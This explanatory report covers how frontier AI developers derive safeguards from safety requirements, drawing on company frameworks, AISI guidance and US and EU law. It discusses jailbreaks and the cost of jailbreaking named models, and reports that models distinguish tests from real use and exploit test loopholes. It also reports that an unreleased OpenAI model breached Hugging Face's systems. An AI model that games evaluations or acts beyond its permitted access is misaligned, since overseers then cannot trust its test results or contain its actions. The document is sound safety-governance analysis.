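# How frontier AI developers derive safeguards from stated safety requirements

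## From a possible harm to a safeguard: the basic steps

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these models have enough knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security to help a person do serious harm, so their developers add protective measures before offering them to the public. A *safety requirement* states what the developer must prevent or ensure, for which actors, under which assumptions and to what standard. A *safeguard* is a technical or organisational measure meant to satisfy all or part of a requirement.

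Take an invented developer that offers one model in two ways: through an app, and through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Its tests suggest that the model could help novices make biological weapons. The developer sets three requirements:

- R1: no novice gets sustained help with such a weapon through any of its products.
- R2: no criminal group steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
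- R3: the developer closes every discovered bypass within a fixed time.

R1, R2 and R3 do not include specific safeguards, such as a filter, a password or a night shift. The developer chooses those later and can change them without changing the requirements.

### Why the developer cannot just look inside

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines "frontier" by capability, with no set threshold for a model's size or the computing power behind it, so what counts as frontier changes as the technology advances. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, uses "model" for the trained network and "system" for that network combined with an interface, safety filters and a particular setting. One model can be part of many systems, some riskier than others, and R1 applies to all of them.

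An engineer can, at least in principle, find out how a conventional program will behave by reading its code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, explains that a deep learning model instead learns its tasks from examples, without hand-written instructions for them. Whenever the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the network's units. Nobody wrote a line of code that determines what the model does when a stranger asks about pathogens, so an engineer can't find out by reading the code.

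Testing has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. In 2025, several companies finished their pre-release tests and could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. Adding safeguards when a danger cannot be ruled out requires much less evidence than waiting until it is demonstrated, which is sensible when tests can miss things.

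### From the harm to the argument

The derivation starts with a harm, which for R1 is mass death from a weapon its maker could not have built without help. The developer then needs a *threat model*, an account of who or what could use the AI model to cause the harm, by what steps and with what resources. Suppose the threat model describes someone without laboratory training who has an ordinary account and weeks to work, and who keeps asking follow-up questions. Each route from access to harm is a *threat pathway*, and this person has at least two, one through the app and one through the API. The guesses about skill, money and patience matter because a measure that stops a curious amateur may hardly slow a professional.

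To turn the threat model into a requirement, the developer asks what must be true for the pathway to harm to remain blocked. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gives an example. It starts with a line in a usage policy that forbids users to carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model, and rewrites it as a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from being able to do so. It also suggests adding the threat actors and any assumptions. With this change, a successful attack means that the developer has failed to meet its requirement, not only that a user has broken the policy.

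The developer chooses safeguards only at this point. For R1, it might train the model to refuse, run a second model that screens questions and answers, and check who its API customers are. Each of these covers part of R1, and each can work as designed while R1 fails. If the screening model runs in the app but a customer's product uses the main model without screening, the novice will eventually find that product. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting how adequate the safeguards are for every major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers.

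The novice may also defeat the safeguards directly with a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, so it would be far more useful to the novice in R1, who needs help repeatedly, than one that unlocks a single answer.

The next step is to gather evidence, and for R1 much of it will come from *red-teaming*, which means testing safeguards by having people or models try to defeat them. Unlike a fixed set of test questions, a red team can adapt its attacks to the system, but its failure to find a problem is harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues warn that such a failure does not make the risk low, and that results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. Readers therefore can't conclude much about R1 from a report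 that a red team found nothing unless the developer also says how good the attackers were, how long they tried and which product they tested.

In the last step, the developer argues that the test evidence is enough to show that the safeguards satisfy R1, and that satisfying R1 keeps the risk acceptable. This argument, written out in full, is called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that a safety case must be about outcomes, so following good practice at every step does not by itself show that a system is safe enough.

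R2 and R3 follow the same steps. R2 is based on a threat model in which a criminal group copies the weights and runs them on its own machines. The safeguards limit which staff and computers can access the weights, and the evidence might come from a staged break-in. R3 calls for a channel for people to report bypasses, and for staff with the authority to change a filter at short notice. A dated log of bypasses and repairs would show whether staff meet the time limit.

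The three requirements also depend on one another. R3 is needed because R1 will sometimes fail, and it limits how long a failure can last. R1 in turn depends on R2, because a gang with its own copy of the weights can run the model without the screening model and has no account for the developer to close.

### The same order in car engineering

None of this began with AI. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with harm from malfunctioning control systems, and its generic international standard, IEC 61508, has industrial plants in view. The car industry has its own adaptation, ISO 26262, and one part of it, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), includes a compact example about airbags:

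| Step | The airbag |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The airbag deploys when it should not |
| Safety goal | It deploys only in a crash that requires it |
| Functional requirement | A redundant function detects whether the car is in a collision |
| Technical requirement | Two independent accelerometers, facing different ways, and two independent firing circuits, both of which must close |

Before writing the safety goal, engineers estimate how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the situation and how far those involved could still control the outcome. From these estimates they assign the danger a level from A to D, which determines how demanding the later work must be. The goal doesn't specify accelerometers, so it would still apply if a designer detected the crash by some other means, just as R1 would still apply if the filter changed.

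Car safety requirements belong to a particular system, and this principle carries over particularly well to AI. In *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues applied the standard to two generic steering designs for the US Department of Transportation. They found four potential hazards for power steering and six for steer-by-wire, where no mechanical link joins the steering wheel to the road wheels in normal operation. Only three hazards appeared on both lists. An AI developer that analyses its app and assumes the result holds for its API could similarly miss hazards.

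The other is the habit of writing down assumptions. In *A Reference Example on the Specification of Safety Requirements using ISO 26262*, Westman and Nyberg worked through the fuel gauge on Scania trucks, whose safety goal is that the gauge must not mislead the driver while the parking brake is off. Beside the goal, they listed the assumptions the control unit depends on, such as the fuel sensor being correctly positioned in the tank. If it is not, the control unit cannot guarantee the goal, however good its software. R1 has similar assumptions. The developer may be assuming that novices do not pool their accounts, or that an API customer does not resell access to strangers.

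### A learned component and an adversary who adapts

The same order of steps works for cars and frontier models, but it gives less assurance for the models. For a truck's fuel gauge, Westman and Nyberg could break the safety goal down into requirements on single functions in the C code, each small enough to check. R1 can't be broken down that far. The developer can assign refusal to the model and screening to a filter, which is often a learned model as well. The breakdown stops there because no engineer assigned refusal to any particular part of the network, so below that level the developer has test results instead of the specifications a car maker would have.

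AI developers also have to plan for adversaries. The ISO standard covers only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. Its 2018 edition adds references to cybersecurity, but the airbag example is still about parts that break. Two independent accelerometers protect the driver because one fault is unlikely to affect both at once. Someone attacking a model, however, can search for an input that defeats both the refusal training and the filter, try again after every failure, and tell others what worked. Layers of safeguards still help, and Bengio and colleagues describe this defence in depth as an important tool, assuming the layers are independent, so that when one fails others can still prevent the harm. The developer therefore has to test that independence under attack.

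The cost of the adversary's effort varies widely. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports that the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be broken for less than $300, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the tests. These results hold only for the date of the test, because the developer can later repair a weakness and a new jailbreak can defeat a safeguard that held a month earlier. Car makers complete their safety validation before volume production begins, but a frontier developer that validated only once would soon be relying on old results, which is why something like R3 is needed.

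### The AI Security Institute's five steps

In February 2025 the AI Security Institute set out a sequence of this kind for developers, together with a template of questions for them to answer. Its subject is misuse safeguards, which in the full paper, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, are technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions from an AI system. The steps are these:

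1. State the requirements. The developer can derive them from its safety framework (its published policy on severe risks), from other commitments or from its usage policy.
2. Plan the safeguards. The Institute distinguishes *system safeguards*, which stop a person who has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, from *access safeguards*, which keep that person out altogether. *Maintenance safeguards* are there to keep both kinds effective over time.
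3. Document the evidence. This can include red-teaming of the whole set of safeguards or of one component, runs on existing datasets and automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since safeguards that were strong enough at release may not stay so as new jailbreaks develop.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient, and write down why. The Institute sees value in showing this justification to third parties for criticism and in publishing it, with redactions where necessary.

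For R1, the developer would describe the novice and its assumptions about them in step one, list the refusal training, screening model and customer checks in step two, and bring in an outside red team in step three. R3 mostly concerns the maintenance safeguards and step four. The sequence starts later than the car standard, ISO 26262, which begins with a hazard analysis. The Institute lets a developer start from an existing policy, and if that policy missed a danger, the later steps may not identify it.

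Step five, judging whether the safeguards are sufficient, is the least settled. The AI Security Institute tells developers to make this judgment, but GovAI finds there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective, or how they should be strengthened as models become more capable. Two developers could therefore follow all five steps on similar evidence and reach opposite conclusions. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a later paper from the Institute, offers an example safety case to connect test results with decisions.

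The scope is deliberately narrow too. The steps cover only people's misuse of a model and leave out harm that a model might do without anyone asking for it. The AI Security Institute also excludes security measures against theft of the model, so the invented developer needs a separate security analysis for R2. Without one, it could complete every step for R1 and R3 and still lose the weights to a criminal group, which could then run the model without the developer's filters.

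## Where the requirements come from: company frameworks and law

A developer that follows the AI Security Institute's steps may start from a policy it already has. For the largest developers, this is usually their published policy on severe risks, called a *frontier safety framework*. Most frameworks use *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards or a stronger argument for safety. The EU, California and New York have since written laws that rely on such frameworks. The invented developer would therefore find versions of R1 and R2 already published, some of which leave much more to the company's judgment than others.

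### OpenAI: safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, an ability must be measurable and have a plausible causal path to severe harm. The harm must also have been impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

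Each category has two thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI won't deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk, and it requires security controls during development. A Critical model also needs these safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

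OpenAI's High threshold for biology is close to the invented developer's situation. A model reaches it if it gives "novices" meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could do with unlimited access to 2021 tools. OpenAI then requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment (corresponding to R1) and security controls (corresponding to R2). But OpenAI counts as a novice anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while the person in the invented threat model has no laboratory training. A developer that copied OpenAI's wording would have to stop a somewhat more capable person than the one in its threat model.

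OpenAI gives no figure for "sufficiently". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI's post on the April 2025 update, the group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then assesses the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. These people judge whether the requirement is met, so an outsider can't tell from the wording alone which safeguards would pass.

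The April 2025 text is stricter at the Critical level but less specific. OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards would be good enough, so it promised to halt further development until it had. It reached that point in August 2026 with a model called Astra. OpenAI delayed parts of the work and introduced new security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was Critical for cybersecurity and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk for release.

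By then OpenAI had said that the framework needed to change. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was in progress, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The same day, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework to bring safeguards together across training and deployment. Six weeks later, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training runs. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers safeguards at each stage from sandboxed research to external deployment. No new edition of the Preparedness Framework had appeared by early December 2026, so the April 2025 wording remains in force.

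### Google DeepMind: an adequate case at each critical level

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) defines "critical capability levels" as those at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. When a model reaches such a level for misuse, the company develops safeguards and a safety case, which must show that the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. The company makes the model generally available only after a governance body finds the case adequate.

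Google DeepMind treats theft of the weights separately. For each critical capability level, it recommends a security level based on a five-step scale from the research institute RAND. SL1 is the weakest level, and SL5 is meant to stop the most capable states. R1 and R2 would therefore be separate requirements with separate standards. The word "acceptable" leaves about as much room for judgment as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", but Google DeepMind has to produce an argument that reviewers can reject.

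### Anthropic: from prescribed levels to a "strong argument"

Anthropic (2026) describes its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, as a set of if-then commitments under which the company should introduce a stricter set of safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in significant detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models.

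Anthropic loosened the lists well before it dropped them. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced many of the specific ASL-3 measures with standards that the safeguards had to meet. Anthropic (2026) separately published its plan for meeting those standards and called it non-binding. The plan had four layers: control over who gets access, classifiers that screen questions and answers in real time, slower and more thorough monitoring, and rapid response to jailbreaks detected after the event. The invented developer makes the same division between a binding standard and a changeable plan when it leaves filters out of R1.

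Small edits to a standard can matter as much as rewrites. In May 2025, just as Anthropic was activating ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic based the change on its threat model. It thought a biological catastrophe would involve large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them that access. R2 raises the same question, because it names criminal groups but does not specify whether they include a gang with a bribed engineer.

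Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic revised it four times in the following five months, and on 2 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, effective 8 July, as the latest. The centre of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a table that pairs each capability threshold with the company's own plans and with what it recommends for the whole industry. In shortened form:

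| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | The "strong argument" it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known types of chemical or biological weapon for people with basic technical training | Keep protections at least as robust as ASL-3, including classifiers, controlled access, red-teaming and security | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe through products or stolen weights |
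| A substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Even well-resourced groups do not become significantly more likely to do so, which probably requires security around RAND's SL4 |
| AI systems in high-stakes positions that could plausibly carry out sabotage | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the level of risk | The systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
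| Automation or dramatic acceleration of research in key fields, AI included | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and better internal red-teaming | State-backed users and malicious insiders gain no significant help towards catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves |

For known weapons, one sentence of the industry-wide recommendation contains both R1 and R2, since it covers use of the products and theft of the weights. Anthropic adds that the argument will probably need restrictions on the model's behaviour or quick action against violations, with a strong case that attackers cannot reliably and sustainably get round them. It also asks for precautions against opportunistic theft. Each developer decides how to achieve this. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that companies may have very different ideas of a good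 risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

The gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations grows as AI abilities become more dangerous. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation continuously, though it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, and it makes no unilateral guarantee about the level of safety.

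The research threshold also shows how hard it is to write a workable trigger. Anthropic counts it as met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate for reasons that plausibly include automation. Double the rate means two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and at double the rate it would be 81-fold (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not met when AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, leaving the overall rate unchanged.

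On 10 November Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in a document dated a day earlier, the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2 was not considered to have met it. Both judgments can be true, because the first concerns the direction of the company's research and the second a single model. A threshold that depends on a forecast can at least give a developer time to prepare, while one that depends on tests of a finished model may not.

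### The dispute over Anthropic's rewrite

The first of Anthropic's three reasons for the new structure was that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected. In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results remained ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, but found that it had only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act while the risk was uncertain.

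The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped governments would respond as models crossed dangerous thresholds, but it found that they had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness and growth. The third was that a company acting alone might be unable to meet the higher standards. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that SL5 security is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

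These rest on an argument about collective action. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. On this view, a promise that binds only one company could make the world less safe.

Critics saw the change as a broken promise. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), opened by calling itself a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks below acceptable levels. In 2026 Anthropic wrote of its industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Time magazine reported that the company had dropped its flagship safety pledge. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models,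 told the magazine that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger could increase gradually without any single moment causing alarm, because no set threshold would halt development.

Part of Anthropic's answer is that the alternatives were worse. It considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance would be easy, but decided that this would undermine the policy's intent. It now publishes regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of dated goals on which it publicly grades itself. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. In April 2026, the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate.

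The critics are right about what the text says. Missing safeguards were a reason to stop under the old policy, but under the new one the company may only have to disclose and justify them. The collective-action argument might still show that the change was wise, but it rests on a prediction about a situation that Anthropic concedes "has not yet arisen". A promise to stop is also most useful when stopping is expensive, which is when a company has most reason to conclude that stopping while others continue would achieve nothing.

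Anthropic's conduct since then is somewhat reassuring. One roadmap goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls the company's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral" and proposes legislation to cover the whole industry. The old policy could have required this sort of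 pause, but a later chief executive who disagreed with the current one would be free to end it.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

All three companies let some of their requirements depend on what others do. OpenAI added such a clause to its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model it judged a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework allows this only if OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has released such a system without comparable safeguards, and judges that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

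Anthropic's competitor clauses mostly work in the opposite direction, by adding duties. They apply in three situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
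- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if it has to.
- A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match the result, without necessarily delaying anything.

There is a large gap between the first two situations. If several companies are close together at the frontier and one of them has weak safeguards, neither promise to delay applies, and commercial pressure is likely to be greatest. Anthropic may then argue from *marginal risk*, meaning that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints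 some of the directors, must both explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic has also committed to saying when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, however small its share of the total.

Google DeepMind's version is more general. The company recommends some mitigations for the industry as a whole, because they do little for society unless all relevant developers adopt them. It says its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same.

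The invented developer can check R1 as written against its own products. If it added a clause such as "unless a rival already offers the same help", it would also need evidence about the rival's model and safeguards, such as FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to jailbreak each of the leading models. That evidence goes out of date quickly. The clause would also raise a moral problem, because two developers could each cite the other's weak safeguards as a reason to relax their own. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival is meant to prevent this, but it still allows a company to weaken its safeguards gradually as the least careful company weakens its own.

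### What the law requires of safeguards

A company can rewrite its framework whenever its board agrees. Laws are harder to change, but those passed so far mostly require developers to have a framework and follow it, and they include little about how strong the safeguards must be.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest, requiring providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk and to give the model adequate cybersecurity protection. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers can voluntarily use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter covers these requirements in detail.

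Signatories to that chapter agree to implement safety mitigations that are appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for instance against jailbreaks, taking into account how they release the model. The chapter's examples include filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and releasing it in stages. Signatories must define in advance the level of risk they will accept, with a safety margin, and may proceed only if the risks meet those criteria. For security, they must set a goal naming the threat actors they intend to keep out, including insiders and non-state outsiders. These commitments are close in form to R1 and R2, although each company still decides which risks are acceptable.

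California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes its approach to a list of subjects. Several concern safeguards:

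- applying mitigations on the basis of its assessments of catastrophic risk;
- reviewing whether those mitigations are adequate when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess how effective the mitigations are;
- securing unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfer;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.

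SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it judges its mitigations, but sets no standard of proof that the judgment must meet. It does not require a safety case, though some summaries say it does. Most of the law's force comes from requiring developers to "comply with" their own published frameworks. Once the invented developer has published R1 as part of its framework, ignoring R1 could break state law, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The developer may still weaken R1 if it publishes the modified framework and its reasons within 30 days. The risk of penalties gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep published requirements vague, which conflicts with the law's aim of transparency.

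New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have required large developers to implement appropriate safeguards and forbidden them to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that replaced the ban with a requirement to publish frameworks, bringing it much closer to California's approach. The amended law is due to take effect in January 2027.

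All three set deadlines for reporting to the authorities, but none sets a deadline for repairs like the one in R3. New York's deadline is 72 hours after a developer determines that a safety incident has occurred. California's is generally 15 days, or 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Signatories to the European code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of model weights. The invented developer could meet all of these deadlines without fixing the bypass, so R3 has to come from the developer's own threat model.

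### Mapping the law onto a company's own policy

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presented as an explanation of how its safety and security practices align with California's law and the European code. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, and the new document applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. According to the new document, the two frameworks together describe the company's practices, but they may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the new one depends on thresholds of computing power.

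California's law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and if it arises from certain causes, such as expert-level help with biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, starting at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that seriously injured 200 people would meet the law's threshold but fall well below OpenAI's. A developer that assessed only harms on OpenAI's scale could miss risks the law requires it to consider.

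The list of risks differs as well. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category, and Fortune reported that the company would address manipulation through its terms of service and usage monitoring. The European code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, and the Frontier Governance Framework lists it too. The law thus returned the risk to OpenAI's formal process a year after the company removed it.

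Anthropic has made the same separation. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in the Responsible Scaling Policy and handles statutory definitions in separate compliance documents, so that the policy can focus on the risks Anthropic considers most important. This is reasonable as long as someone compares the documents. A safeguard engineer at the invented developer shouldn't have to discover that R1 covers an attack with thousands of victims while a compliance document covers one with 51. It would be simpler to keep a single list of requirements, note which law or policy each comes from, and use the strictest definition where they overlap.

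### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

The laws rely heavily on company frameworks, so the quality of those frameworks matters. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. The researchers graded each framework on each criterion and combined its grades into a percentage.

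Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 52%. A company could improve a great deal by copying its competitors, but it would still miss about half of the possible score.

These grades measure what companies had written down, not how strong their filters were or how careful their staff were. They also depend on the choice of criteria, and the standards of aviation or nuclear power may be harsh for a field whose tests are still immature. The grades predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so they don't show whether the rewrite made it better or worse.

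The most common gaps directly affect safeguards. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate. They also generally did not specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development, or search systematically for risks they had not yet thought of. Without a stated tolerance, "sufficiently minimize", "acceptable level" and "strong argument" have no fixed meaning, so a safeguard engineer cannot learn from the framework how often a filter may fail.

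## Writing a requirement that can be tested

If a safety requirement is clear enough, several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes this test for risk thresholds, and it also suits safety requirements. A requirement that relies on a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize" would fail the test.

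The AI Security Institute's rewritten usage policy, which requires safeguards to prevent malicious cyberattacks by users, is only partly testable. It could be read as covering every user, including a foreign intelligence agency, so that a single successful attack in a billion conversations would violate it, or as allowing a developer to claim compliance if the safeguards stop most people most of the time. The Institute therefore advises developers to add the threat actors and their assumptions. R1 already specifies an actor, the novice, but doesn't define who counts as a novice or how much help is "sustained".

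### The parts of a complete requirement

A complete requirement specifies the harm, the actor, the products, the stage of the model's lifecycle, the standard, the assumptions, and the finding that would count as failure.

The harm needs its own definition because the meaning of words like "catastrophic" varies even within one company, as OpenAI's two frameworks show. For R1, the developer can use California's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, which is stricter than OpenAI's.

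A testable requirement should specify the actor's skill and budget. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025), which describes a hypothetical developer, defines a novice as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts something as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it, so asking a single alarming question does not qualify. The developer can also use this definition to decide how much skill and money its red team should have.

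Without such figures, the same wording can cover very different situations. OpenAI's High threshold for biology refers to meaningful help for "novice" actors. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices (one in 10,000) to create a threat, or enabling 100% of them.

The products and the stage named in a requirement determine where and when it applies. The unreleased OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 had no monitoring running on it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The lack of monitoring would not have violated a requirement limited to released products. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning, a kind of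 training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as its Sol model, so the requirement now specifies both a stage and a set of models.

Assumptions limit what the developer is promising. Clymer and colleagues, for example, have to assume that their assistant poses the relevant kind of danger only by helping novices along one particular pathway. If a trained biologist could also use it to cause the harm, the rest of their argument would not cover that person. An assumption is most useful if someone can check whether it still holds. A developer that assumes novices don't pool their accounts can look for signs of pooling, but it would struggle to check an assumption that "users are broadly well-intentioned".

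The developer should write down what counts as failure before anyone runs a test. Otherwise it can dismiss an awkward result by deciding that the attack was too slow or too narrow to matter. Writing "a universal jailbreak" isn't enough, because specialists define the term differently. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Clymer and colleagues require an automatic or trivially easy method of turning any question into an input that gets the answer an unguarded model would give. An attack that worked on 60% of requests would meet neither definition, but it could give a novice a great deal of help, so for R1 it is safer to define failure by the number of answers an attack obtains.

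### Four kinds of standard

The standard is the hardest part of a requirement to write. The AI Security Institute, introducing the work by Clymer and colleagues, asks which metrics developers should use for safeguards and what thresholds on those metrics would correspond to a given level of risk. Developers and researchers have four main ways to answer these questions.

*Absolute prevention* means that the harm or the bypass must never happen. One counterexample is enough to fail it, so a failure is hard to deny. Developers have already failed it for jailbreaks. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports the AI Security Institute's finding that every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6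 Sol, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's tests. If every model fails, the standard can't distinguish a model that resists for ten minutes from one that resists for a week. Absolute prevention makes more sense for R2, because a company cannot recall stolen weights and can realistically aim for no thefts by a given type of attacker.

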